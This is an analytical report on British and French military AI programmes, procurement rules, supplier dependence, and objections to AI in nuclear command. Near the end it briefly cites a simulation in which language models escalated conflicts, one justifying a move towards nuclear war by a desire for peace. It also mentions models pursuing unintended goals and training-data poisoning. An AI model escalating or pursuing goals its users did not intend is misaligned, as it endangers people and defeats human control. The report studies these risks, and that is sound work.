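Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) bears more directly on how commanders think. The government announced it in June 2026, and it reports straight to the Chief of the Defence Staff. It works in sprints of six to nine months on drafting military plans, controlling drone swarms, combining intelligence, and understanding the radio and radar signals around a force.

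The software is supposed to support decisions in both intelligence and planning. In intelligence, it is supposed to process what agencies and sensors collect quickly and "with a high degree of assurance", then predict what may happen next. In planning, it is supposed to help staff write good plans faster and adapt them as events change.

Project FRONTIER extends this kind of decision support across defence "at all classifications", from unclassified to the most secret. The UK Ministry of Defence does not mention nuclear planning in its description of either programme. If there is a link, it is the Chief of the Defence Staff. He is also the Prime Minister's senior military adviser, so an assessment that RAID's software helped to write could reach Downing Street through him.

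Air and missile defence will have decision software too. The ministry is buying NEXUS, a cloud-based command system that uses AI, and building a new operations centre for air, space and missile defence.

### Data from the war in Ukraine

On 24 August 2026, Andy Burnham and President Zelensky signed an AI agreement in Kyiv. Reuters' *UK, Ukraine sign AI defence partnership linked to battlefield technology* (2026) reports that it makes Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training military AI. Thousands of cameras and infrared sensors along the front supply the platform's data. The Jerusalem Post reports that the collection has five million annotated images, most of them from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to follow the battle.

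In an annotated image, someone has marked an object and named it, for example "tank" or "Shahed drone". A developer trains a model on many such images, adjusting it until its labels match the human ones, then tests it on new images. Real battlefield images are valuable because they show the smoke, camouflage and wreckage that are hard to stage on a training ground.

However, a model that works in Ukraine may do worse elsewhere. The ministry's rulebook advises developers to use training data from sensors like those on the final system, and to cover the full range of conditions the system will face. Footage from a cheap drone over farmland in Donetsk differs in both sensor and conditions from what a British jet would record over the Norwegian coast. British developers will need their own images, at least for testing.

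Rozouvan (2026) reports in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* that a defence source confirmed Britain was considering the Ukrainian data for decision support and target identification. The first pilot projects are more modest. One uses AI and buried fibre-optic cables to detect intruders at a British defence site. Another explores low-power chips for drones and robots. The British start-ups Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral are involved, according to the UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* (2026).

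The UK Government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) is a statement of political intent with no legal force. In it, the two leaders promise joint work on models and on assurance, meaning evidence that a system is safe to rely on. Each country keeps control of its own data, and the two may share the results with other allies if both agree.

### The partnership with the United States

A month later, Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States on his first visit to the UN General Assembly. Taskforce RAID will work with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office on systems that both countries can use and on protecting infrastructure such as sea lanes and airspace. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls this "the launch of work" on a partnership and gives no budget or list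 of projects.

The government had one result to show from AUKUS. In mid-September, Excalibur, a 12-metre undersea drone built in Plymouth, launched a heavyweight torpedo developed by the United States and Australia. Neither Britain nor the United States had fired a torpedo from an uncrewed submarine before.

The choice of partner makes it harder for the government to present itself as a champion of responsible AI. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) points out that in the same week Burnham called for global AI rules, which Donald Trump rejects. The Pentagon office that will work with RAID is responsible for overseeing responsible AI across the department, but it has staffing and collaboration problems, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight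 office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department had reported 378 uses of AI by then.

Before British forces use foreign AI, a senior British officer or official must be satisfied that it meets British policy, so the ministry cannot rely on American checks alone. This safeguard depends on how much the supplier discloses and whether Britain has enough specialists to examine the AI.

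### Who signs off a system

The ministry's rulebook for AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). The current public version dates from November 2024. It applies to everyone in the ministry and to all kinds of AI, from target recognition to personnel software, except low-risk everyday office tools.

A project team starts by rating the ethical risk of its system, taking account of how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The rating determines who must approve it:

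| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or in exceptional cases a minister |
| Major | A body that covers the whole of defence, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency concerned, which can delegate the decision |

Teams must pay special attention to AI in weapons and in novel or contentious uses, and refer the riskiest cases to the ministry's AI policy unit.

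The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose a team builds targeting software that wrongly labels one ambulance in fifty as a military truck. On its own, the software would be rated severe. If the team counts on an operator to catch each mistake, the team could rate the system as moderate and approve it without asking the ministry's most senior officials. But people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias, so the operator may catch fewer mistakes than the team assumed. The rating would then be too low, and senior officials would not hear about a risk they need to know about.

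The testing rules are more demanding. Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and verifying a model, and a separate team does the verification. They must show that the system works in all the conditions it was designed for, including rare cases, and behaves safely outside them. After an update they must test the old behaviour as well as the new, because a model can lose one skill while learning another. The forces must monitor the system in use and stop using it if the risks become unacceptable.

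The wording is weaker for decision support. In JSP 936, "must" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. An expert "should" check AI output that supports an important or risky decision, and other sources of information "should" be found when AI advises an operator. A team could skip both steps and still comply, although they are the checks most relevant to a leader who relies on advice that AI helped prepare.

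Each military service and agency must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that proper procedures exist and reports on them every year, but does not test or certify systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises the officers' first reports, says that the work is at "a formative stage" and that the biggest difficulty everywhere is a shortage of qualified people. The ministry had already conceded in JSP 936 that many of the supporting tools did not yet exist and that the rules were in many ways an "ideal end state". It has since issued a handbook on applying the rules, and the law firm Burges Salmon advises suppliers to expect closer attention to how they document legal and ethical risks.

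These rules appear to cover nuclear systems, but only by implication. JSP 936 applies to all defence projects that include AI, and lists submarines among the platforms that might carry it. The public text neither exempts nuclear weapons nor adds safeguards for them. The Submarine Delivery Agency and AWE, which makes the warheads, have each named a responsible officer. Stricter nuclear rules may exist in secret, since the ministry removed references to internal policies before publication. On the public text alone, software in the nuclear command system would go through the same ratings as any other software, and the table does not guarantee that a minister would see it.

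JSP 936 commits the ministry to a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026. The investment plan promises new policies on dependable and responsible AI but sets no date for them.

### American suppliers and the "kill switch"

The partnership with Washington adds to an existing dependence on American companies. In September 2025 the ministry announced a strategic partnership with Palantir, which makes software for combining and analysing data, and a £400 million cloud contract with Google. According to Cole and Wilkinson, people in Westminster now worry about a "kill switch", and some policymakers fear that Britain is becoming more dependent on an ally they no longer trust.

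An American company could withdraw a service from Britain after a dispute, or the US government could forbid it to supply updates. Both are more likely than a literal kill switch, which would be hidden code that lets somebody in the United States turn off a British system. A model that runs on the company's servers could stop working the same day, while one that runs on British machines would keep working but slowly become less useful as the enemy introduced equipment it had not been trained to recognise.

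Keeping British data in Britain therefore solves only part of the problem. The ministry could own every image in its secret cloud and still be unable to search them quickly if the search software were withdrawn.

Official policy shows that the ministry knows of the risk. JSP 936 advises teams to consider how foreign export controls on data, algorithms and models might limit Britain's freedom to run, modify and upgrade its AI. It also advises them to settle who owns the data, algorithms and models when they sign a contract, but it requires neither step.

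More broadly, ministers want to build more in Britain. They describe the targeting web as "UK sovereign" and plan to spend more on computing through Project FRONTIER. When the Ukraine agreement was signed, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called it "AI sovereignty in practice". That claim is fair for the models but weaker for the computing infrastructure they depend on, because a British company can train a model on Ukrainian images and still run it on American chips in an American cloud.

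Britain accepted a similar bargain with Trident, which the ministry defends by pointing out that the codes and firing equipment are British. To offer the same assurance about AI, Britain would need to control the models, and the computers that run them, in any system it could not fight without. Cole and Wilkinson expect Britain to keep relying on American technology. They ask for mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain uses AI, rather than a break with American suppliers.

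### Whether scrutiny is keeping up

Other critics think the ministry is adopting AI faster than anyone can check. Overton's *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, private contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have made buying faster without adapting it to AI, and that it takes specialist judgement to tell whether a product works. It urges the ministry to become an "intelligent customer", a phrase defence officials used in their own 2025 report when they warned that some parts of the ministry lacked the maturity to be one.

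The investment plan depends on more than £10 billion of efficiency savings, which techUK's *DefTech and the DIP* identifies as the main risk to delivery. These savings may fall on testers and auditors, who are easier to cut than equipment that ministers have already announced.

A Freedom of Information request exposed another gap in November 2026. The ministry keeps no central record of where staff use AI in policy documents and leaves individuals to verify the output, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). JSP 936 requires a label on anything made with the help of AI, but its exemption for low-risk office tools could cover a lot of drafting. If a chatbot's mistake entered a policy paper and other officials copied it, the ministry would have no central record to help trace it.

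The ministry rejects the idea that it avoids challenge. In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, it told peers it was consulting technologists, ethicists, lawyers and civil society groups about AI in weapons. An ethics panel that includes critics had met ten times by October 2025. The panel provides outside challenge, but its role is to advise. Officials defend local approval of most systems as a balance between speed and safety.

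Parliament will get regular reports on the investment plan, the first by July 2027. The ministry has promised that they will cover progress and changes in spending. MPs would learn from them whether the targeting web is late or over budget, but not how often its software is wrong.

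## France's military AI under national control

France builds its own nuclear missiles, submarines and aircraft, and its officials want similar control over the AI that its forces rely on. Bertrand Rondepierre, the director of the armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, told a parliamentary committee in January 2025 that sovereignty required an ability to do AI work in-house, particularly when it is connected with deterrence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2025). He also called deterrence the ultimate example of a use that remains under state control.

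He did not spell out his reasoning, but it can be inferred. If a foreign company supplied the software that sorted a President's warnings, it could withdraw the software in a dispute, or its government could force it to. Its engineers would also know what the software tended to miss. Either would give outsiders some leverage over a decision that Macron has refused to share even with allies. The same worry applies to conventional forces, which France wants to use to contain a war before it reaches the nuclear threshold. If the army lost its command software, a President might have to decide sooner whether to use nuclear weapons. The argument is weak for payroll software, and French policy has allowed for that from the start.

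### From the 2019 strategy to the 2026 defence council

The Ministère des Armées' first AI strategy, *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019), called for more national control over some uses of AI than others. The ministry could buy commercial products for personnel and accounting, where its needs resembled those of any large company. But it would have to invest in designing its own AI for military infrared, radar and sonar data, because civilian firms were not developing any. Even there, it expected to build mostly on open-source algorithms, which anyone may use and change. It wanted to benefit from the big digital companies, many of them foreign, without becoming dependent on them.

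When Rondepierre took up his post in February 2024, the French Ministry of Armed Forces already had about 400 possible uses for AI but had difficulty getting them to the forces. A ministerial instruction of 18 January 2024 had just set out a strategy to speed this up across every service and directorate. The agency AMIAD was established on 1 May. The *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, written by the ministry's ethics committee, gives the agency's purpose as guaranteeing the ministry's sovereign control over AI.

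On 19 June 2026, Vautrin, the armed forces minister, designated defence AI an essential security interest. EU law lets a government use exceptional purchasing procedures to protect such an interest. The Ministère des Armées complained in its press release, *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), that ordinary procedures made it hard to combine speed, advanced technology and trusted suppliers. Vautrin said that some purchases would now take weeks instead of months, and that the decision put AI on the same level as deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. That comparison was about AI's political and legal rank and is not evidence that AI has entered the nuclear command system.

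The designation covers AI in systems that allow the use or suppression of force, but Vautrin's examples also included cybersecurity, intelligence and the preparation of the forces. AMIAD has to implement the decision, and a broad reading would take a lot of software out of ordinary competition. That would help the ministry favour suppliers it trusts, but rivals would have fewer chances to challenge a bad choice.

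Macron then devoted a whole defence council meeting to AI on 14 October 2026, according to Loupia (2026) in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. A President would very probably consult this council before using nuclear weapons. The meeting was held to examine the challenges of AI and set French priorities at home and in Europe, according to Балакирев (2026) in *Макрон созвал совет по нацбезопасности из-за ИИ*, a Russian state media item that relays *Le Figaro*. The presidency ranked AI alongside space and *le nucléaire*, which covers power stations as well as weapons.

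### How AMIAD works

AMIAD answers directly to the minister. Its main site is at Bruz in Brittany, and a smaller research team works near Paris. It began with about fifty experts from elsewhere in the ministry, had 105 people at Bruz by January 2025, and aimed for 300 experts by the end of 2026. Three-quarters of its recruits are technical. Rondepierre, who came from Google DeepMind, wanted a tenth of the staff to be serving officers and soldiers who would spend two or three years there and then take their knowledge of AI back to the forces.

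France planned to spend more than €2 billion on military AI between 2024 and 2030, or roughly €300 million a year. AMIAD controls only part of this money. The procurement directorate (DGA) has kept many of the programmes, including the uncrewed combat aircraft. Rondepierre admitted that he sometimes met reluctance in programmes he did not run.

AMIAD works on office software, on analysis for staffs who have time to think, and on software embedded in missiles or aircraft that must react at once. Rondepierre sees no reason to use his own engineers if a company offers the right quality at the right price and time. By early 2025 the agency had delivered a chatbot for the ministry and was working with the army, which had displayed a gun with an aiming aid for shooting down drones. It was also preparing with the air force to test software that learns air combat in a simulator by trying moves and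 keeping the ones that succeed, though Rondepierre would not give a date for a flight.

DeMAIA, which AMIAD presented at an arms fair in 2024, is one of its simpler tools. It searches the images from six cameras on a Griffon armoured vehicle for people or equipment up to three kilometres away, and marks each detection with a red rectangle on the crew's screen. The crew decides what the object is and what to do. They can check each rectangle by looking at it, but they are less likely to notice a soldier the software has not marked.

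AMIAD cannot send classified images to an ordinary commercial cloud, which limits where it can work. In October 2024 the ministry announced a classified supercomputer from the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange. It was due to start work at the end of 2025. A deputy at the hearing described it as the largest classified computing capacity for AI in Europe. The ministry called it Asgard, but it is unrelated to Britain's ASGARD targeting project.

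Rondepierre said that retraining a large language model, the kind of generative model behind chatbots, for defence would take up the ministry's entire existing computer. AMIAD therefore has a strong reason to adapt models that others have trained. It also has trouble combining data, because French secrecy rules were developed around paper documents in safes and the ministry keeps intelligence, tactical and logistics data in separate systems with different classifications. Rondepierre called finding a way to combine them his main challenge for 2025.

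### Arcadia, a French alternative to Maven

Arcadia, the largest French project, depends on solving that problem. It is a planned command system that uses AI to merge battlefield data into a single picture for commanders. At a briefing, General Patrick Justel, the deputy chief of the army staff, called it France's response to Maven, the American system that NATO bought from Palantir in 2025 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*).

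Such systems take data from satellites, radars, drones, electronic sensors and individual soldiers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*). Suppose a drone films a lorry near a bridge, a radar detects a moving vehicle there two minutes later, and a soldier radios that he can see two vehicles. There may be anywhere from two to four vehicles, and the software has to choose a number to show on the map. A commander will plan against that number if the map is all they see, but can disagree with it if they can open each symbol and check the film, radar track and soldier's message behind it.

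The army tried Arcadia in exercises in Romania and France, then planned to connect it with allied systems at a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026. The ministry showed Arcadia to the press on 29 September, and it will enter service at the end of 2027 at the earliest, according to Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*. The army has also developed a language model for staff officers, Berthier, named after Napoleon's chief of staff.

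Justel complained that NATO's use of Maven raised questions of digital sovereignty, and that Maven had not adopted NATO's rules for connecting national networks, which Arcadia's designers had followed. Palantir replied that Maven complies with the principles of those rules and that it was working towards official certification. A NATO spokesman said Maven was compatible with other systems and that members could choose their own. Certification could resolve the complaint about connecting networks, but the one about sovereignty would remain because Palantir is American.

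Germany has used the sovereignty argument against France. Internal government notes that *Politico* obtained show that German officials worried Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on a French one, Stanciuc reports. They did not want it to undermine Germany's own plans, although they accepted that Germany would have to exchange information with it. The European Union has refused to fund the project, and La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) says this is because it is too French for now. France wants other European countries to buy Arcadia, but buyers such as Germany or Poland would have little control over a system that France fully controls.

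French companies were still competing for the work in October 2026. The army developed the early version with Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. Thales has since built its own competing version in five months and plans to bid for every layer of the system, according to La Lettre's *Thales CEO Patrice Caine goes all-in to win billions* (2026). The ministry could replace one supplier and keep the others if different companies supply the layers. If Thales wins them all, France will depend on a single supplier, although that supplier is subject to French law.

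Artemis, the earlier project on which Arcadia builds, is a reason for caution about the timetable. The ministry entrusted Artemis, a system for processing large amounts of defence data, to Thales and Atos in 2022. In 2025 a deputy complained that it had produced nothing concrete. Rondepierre, who had conceived it ten years before, said that the technology had probably not been mature and that the idea had been right but a little too early.

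### The Mistral partnership and Pendragon

Mistral AI is a French company that makes large language models. Rondepierre valued its French roots and international reputation. He said AMIAD gets Mistral's expertise, while Mistral gains a demanding customer with problems that few others have, such as analysing satellite images. He did not want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because that would distract it from its main business. The forces therefore benefit from Mistral's commercial success, but could suffer if it fails or is sold to a foreign owner.

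*« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the ministry was using Mistral's technology to draft arms contracts, plan naval missions and run Pendragon, a robotic unit. The human role is quite different in each. When a model drafts a contract from a list of requirements, a lawyer can read every clause before anyone signs. For a naval mission, a model might propose a route based on the ship's orders and fuel, the weather and known threats. An officer can check that route against a chart but may never see a better one that the model rejected.

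Pendragon leaves less time for checking because its software controls the movement of machines. In a hypothetical case, an officer might order such a unit to inspect a farm. The software would divide the order into tasks, send a drone over the roof and two ground robots to the gate, and combine their camera footage. If a man in the yard seemed to be carrying a rifle, somebody would have to decide whether it was a rifle and whether to fire.

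Rondepierre described two ways for a commander to keep responsibility for armed drones in general. The commander can approve each decision to fire, which keeps a human in the loop. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, the commander can instead set the conditions for firing before the drone leaves. Nobody can then approve or stop the shot, so no human is in or on the loop at the moment of firing. Rondepierre said the choice belonged to commanders, not to AMIAD. Using the second method for a nuclear missile would break the 2022 commitment.

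Deputies also asked whether people could keep up with AI. One cited Israel, where operators were said to spend very little time examining the targets that software suggested. Rondepierre declined to comment on current events, but he agreed that people can no longer follow if the time between observing and acting falls towards zero. He thought designers could prevent this by leaving room for meaningful decisions. Arcadia's purpose conflicts with that approach, since it is meant to match a system marketed for its speed.

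### The ethics committee's opinion

The Defence Ethics Committee advises the minister, who chooses its eighteen members. They include officers, officials and academics, and the chairman comes from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In January 2025 the committee issued an opinion setting out nine principles and twelve recommendations on AI in the armed forces.

The committee believes that an AI system cannot be held responsible, so a person must answer for every use of force, and the forces should establish who that is before the fighting starts. It recommends clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution, which should include manufacturers, programmers and the people who label training data. Commanders keep the central role of assessing the situation, deciding how much to delegate to the software, and reporting their decisions to their superiors.

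This would mean little if commanders felt obliged to follow the software, so the committee insists on their right to overrule it. It considers their doubts legitimate even when based on intuition, and expects them to check "whenever possible". It also wants soldiers to learn to recognise when an AI function is failing, and to keep the skills to fight without it. For AI used to identify targets or open fire, the committee recommends a legal review, tests for each defined use, and new tests as the system changes.

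The committee allows much more automation when time is short. If an enemy launches more drones or missiles than people can handle, it accepts that software must take over some tasks, and it lets commanders raise or lower the level of automation as needed. It even asks for decision support that can offer reliable "instinctive solutions" to a commander who is mentally overloaded. But an overloaded commander is least able to spot a bad suggestion, so the right to disagree would be hardest to use when it was most needed. The committee recognises the danger of relying too much on AI, but its main remedy is training.

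The opinion does not mention nuclear weapons or deterrence. Some of its principles are broad enough to apply to them, since it requires human responsibility "in all circumstances" and discusses both strategic and tactical command. However, its flexible approach to automation has no nuclear exception. Read literally, it would let a strategic commander automate more as time ran out, whereas the 2022 commitment requires human control of every critical action. The members may have regarded nuclear use as a matter for the President. The public text of Britain's rulebook, JSP 936, has the same gap.

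The opinion supports national control. The committee wants the forces to train and test models on data they control, as far as possible, and tells the government to accept the cost. It opposes banning any line of research, because the forces need to understand weapons that an enemy might use even if France would not. EU rules on civilian AI exempt military systems, but the committee fears they could still weaken European research until only "AI developed by others" is left.

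### Foreign chips, cloud services and software

France already depends on foreign suppliers for its AI hardware. One deputy asked how the country could claim technological sovereignty when it relied so heavily on Asian semiconductors. Rondepierre answered that Nvidia, the American chip designer, had a near-monopoly on the processors used for AI, and that the ministry had to buy them through its partners. He said the problem went far beyond his job, and that the finance ministry and the presidency were discussing it at the highest level. Replacing Nvidia's processors with a European alternative would not be simple, because AI software is closely tied to the processors it runs on.

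An American ban on sales would not stop Asgard from running, since France would keep the chips it had. But Rondepierre warned that the machine would be obsolete within a few years, and without new chips French engineers would have to train their models on ageing equipment while other countries moved ahead. Spare parts could become a problem sooner.

Software and cloud services are a further weakness. In June 2026 Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* described dependence on American technology as a central issue for the French forces' freedom of action. Rondepierre had already conceded that the ministry had to use technology controlled by foreign private companies. He wanted AMIAD to learn to manage alone, for example if developers stopped publishing their models as open source.

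In the meantime, AMIAD audits outside tools for security and for alignment, meaning whether they behave as their users intend. Rondepierre said the purpose was to know precisely what was inside them. That aim is reasonable for ordinary code but too ambitious for machine learning, because even complete access to a model, including one trained in France, does not show how it will respond to an unfamiliar situation.

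French ownership does not make a supplier secure either. Foreign hackers who got into its network might be able to copy or alter its models. Loupia points out that new security duties for companies depend on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had not debated in full session by October 2026, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

The chief of the defence staff said in October 2026 that France could rely on neither China nor the United States to master its data, according to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026). In its June press release, the ministry said more modestly that France must be sovereign in designing and operating its systems and must control the dependencies to which it consents. The ministry's version fits the facts better, because France has consented to Nvidia's processors and an American manufacturer's supercomputer, while trying to avoid depending on foreign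 companies for the models and command software that run on them.

### Who can withdraw, inspect or change the AI

Britain and France both use American technology, but in different parts of their systems.

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Who could withdraw it | Palantir or Google could stop a service, or the US government could order them to | The US government could block new Nvidia chips; French suppliers could stop supporting models or command software |
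| Who can inspect it | A senior officer or official must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, but needs the supplier to disclose enough | AMIAD audits outside tools, and can see everything in those it builds |
| Who can change it | The contract decides; JSP 936 advises teams to settle ownership but does not require it | AMIAD can change its own and open-source models; the contract decides for the rest |

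Withdrawal would hurt Britain faster, since a chip embargo would take years to weaken France. The French government also has more ways to pressure a supplier in Paris than the British government has to pressure one in the United States. Still, France cannot avoid American software altogether. French officers who serve in NATO headquarters will encounter Maven there, and Arcadia has to exchange data with it.

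France has an advantage in inspecting AI systems because the engineers at its agency, AMIAD, build AI themselves and so know what to look for. Britain leaves most inspection to the service or agency that wants the system. But AMIAD's planned 300 experts have to build software, advise the minister and audit outside products for all the French forces, so they may have little time for each task.

If an enemy brought in new equipment during a war, AMIAD's engineers could retrain their own models straight away, provided they had enough computing power. Britain could do the same with models it develops from Ukrainian data, but it might have to wait for an American supplier to retrain its product.

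One disadvantage of national control is that France must wait longer for its system. Allies can use Maven now, while Arcadia is at least a year from service. Britain is building its own AI command system and talking to NATO about connecting it to Maven, according to Justel. A French colonel at the same briefing thought the British had a well-established concept but lacked some of the technology.

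The two countries differ most clearly on nuclear AI. Rondepierre holds that the state must be able to produce such software itself, while the public text of JSP 936 contains no equivalent rule. Building the software in-house would keep a foreign company from withdrawing it or learning its weaknesses, but France would still depend on Nvidia unless AMIAD could train the models on other processors.

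## Three objections to the official position

Rondepierre wants France to build its nuclear software at home. This would protect it from a foreign supplier, but the software could still contain errors. Critics of the British and French position worry mainly about such errors. Some would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. Others would allow it in some parts of the system, but think a human decision at the end is too weak a safeguard. A few American strategists want more automation, because they fear a president will run out of time to decide.

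### Keeping AI out altogether

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, chaired by Lord Lisvane, published its report *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. The report dealt mainly with autonomous weapons in conventional war, which the committee was prepared to accept under human control. The committee was stricter about nuclear weapons and asked the government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

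In its own summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), the committee accepted that AI could make these systems more effective but thought the dangers too great. It warned that the technology could start an arms race and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, which makes misunderstanding more likely. Hackers could also get into the software or corrupt its training data. The committee also feared that people would mistake statistical correlations for facts. When software reports a 95 per cent chance of an attack, it has found only that the signals resemble patterns its developers labelled as attacks, and those patterns must come from tests and simulations.

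UK Parliament's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records the testimony two specialists on nuclear weapons gave on 15 June 2023. Christopher King, of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, told the committee that the familiar problems of military AI, such as poisoned data and unexplained output, all apply to nuclear weapons, "with the addition of potentially existential consequences". He thought the surest remedy was to eliminate the weapons. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, expected AI to spread into nuclear systems anyway, because rival states feared falling behind. He suggested rules such as mandatory human supervision, back-up systems and a ban on autonomous launch. Neither asked for a ban as wide as the one the committee later recommended.

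A complete ban does have a practical advantage over a partial one. Suppose a government lets software filter sensor data but forbids it to issue warnings. Engineers then update the filter to score each detection. A year later the duty officer's screen sorts detections by score, and the year after that it hides low-scoring ones. Each change is small and saves time, and nobody can name the update that turned the filter into a warning system. If the rule excludes machine learning entirely, officials can refuse the first update without having to prove it dangerous.

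Two analyses that do not call for a complete ban find that key terms in the existing promises are unclear. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a SIPRI paper (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), points out that the 2024 Seoul Blueprint leaves "human control and involvement" open to interpretation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025)
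notes that "the loop" clearly includes the decision to launch, but finds it unclear whether it also includes judging early-warning data or recommending targets.

However, a ban needs boundaries too. Saltini (2025) writes in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a European Leadership Network brief, that rule-based AI has helped to plan launches and guide missiles since the Cold War. Lin adds that nuclear staff almost certainly write their papers on word processors that use AI to suggest the next word. A workable ban would have to exempt both uses.

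The limits of the ban are harder to define. Lisvane told Army Technology that intelligence gathered with AI may inform political and military decisions, although his committee was clear about the risks of handing the decisions themselves to AI. The ban would keep AI out of the nuclear command system, but an intelligence agency outside that system could still use machine learning and send its findings to the Prime Minister. The ban also would not stop an enemy from using AI. King warned that attackers could use it to make early-warning systems falsely report a nuclear strike.

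In the government's formal response of February 2024, the Ministry of Defence restated its promise of human political control, which it was encouraging other nuclear states to copy. It neither accepted nor rejected the ban, though it rejected other recommendations outright, including the committee's definitions of autonomous weapons.

Lisvane complained in the Lords on 19 April 2024 that ministers accepted human control but would not commit to removing AI entirely. The defence minister, the Earl of Minto, replied about "autonomous nuclear weapons" and called on other nuclear states to match Britain's promise, according to Parallel Parliament. But the committee had asked about AI anywhere in the command system, not only weapons that launch themselves.

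Minto did explain why he opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons in general. He said that states that ignore international law could use an agreed definition to constrain states that obey it. The same reasoning could apply to nuclear command, where Britain might give up useful software while an adversary secretly kept its own. That is a reason to be wary of a treaty, but it does not show that Britain would be worse off leaving AI out of its own system.

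Lord West, the retired admiral who questioned ministers in February 2025, had been reading Saltini's brief. He explained his worries to Pashby (2025), in *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ use of AI in nuke systems raised by former Royal Navy boss*. West does not oppose AI in general, but he was "very, very nervous" about it in nuclear command because any error could be catastrophic. The minister's answer did not convince him that anyone was looking at the matter carefully. He accepted that the details must stay secret, but he asked for someone to monitor the work and set ground rules, and he asked to be told who that was. Ministers could meet this demand, which is much smaller than a ban, without disclosing anything about the system.

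The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), a British pressure group, opposes AI in any system related to nuclear weapons. Its general secretary, Sophie Bolt, told Pashby that even a Prime Minister with ultimate control would probably take advice from AI systems. She assumed that such systems are already in place, but the government has not confirmed this.

### A human decision at the end may be too little

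Bolt's worry about advice applies even if no machine ever launches a missile. Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, illustrates it with an imaginary chain of command in which AI does everything between the satellites and the national leader. It processes the sensor data, judges whether an attack is under way and sends the leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human is technically in the loop, since the leader decides. But the leader's only information comes from the software, and automation bias makes people inclined to accept it.

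In November 1979, somebody caused a false alarm by loading a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce, so Lin thinks an AI combining data from all the sensors would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Someone had to look beyond the sensors to recognise the mistake, and a leader who relied on such an AI would lose that check.

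In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with only five, and he knew that the system was new, so he did not report an attack. The signals turned out to be sunlight on clouds. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), an article for the think tank Chatham House, uses the case to explain why false alarms worry nuclear analysts. Petrov drew on knowledge of strategy and of his equipment, which a network trained on infrared images would have lacked unless its designers had found a way to include it.

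Saltini lists four weaknesses of current AI that remain even when a human makes the final decision. Models can state falsehoods with confidence, nobody can fully trace how they reach an answer, they give hackers new ways in, and they may pursue a goal in ways their users never wanted. To illustrate the last weakness, she cites a simulation in which five models tended to escalate conflicts, and one model's output gave a desire for peace as the reason for moving towards nuclear war. She notes that the models the researchers tested had no special training, so the result is weak evidence about purpose-built military software.

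Her brief dates from February 2025, and models have improved greatly since. She expected better technology to remove some of these weaknesses and introduce new ones. Messmer describes another problem that better models will not easily solve. Nuclear crises are so rare that developers have little data from them, and a system trained on other crises may misread the signals.

Critics also disagree about whether AI would give leaders more or less time to decide. Messmer thinks that faster analysis in early-warning systems could give leaders longer to think and to de-escalate. A witness warned the Lords committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that the same speed may shorten the time for decisions, including between nuclear-weapon states. Both could be right. If missiles are due in twenty minutes and software cuts the analysis from ten minutes to one, the leader gains nine minutes. But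 if each side expects the other to act faster because of its software, both may feel they have to decide sooner.

Ministers had heard the objection before West raised it. In March 2023 Lord Reid, a former defence secretary, asked for an assurance that complex digital systems were not undermining the human override on nuclear weapons. Baroness Goldie replied that the government was "certainly not complacent" and repeated the promise of human political control, according to Parallel Parliament. In March 2026 Luke Pollard still gave MPs the same assurance that Lord Coaker had given West, that research into the risks was under way, also according to Parallel Parliament. When Pashby asked Saltini about Coaker's answer, she called the reliance on a human in the loop "dangerously simplistic".

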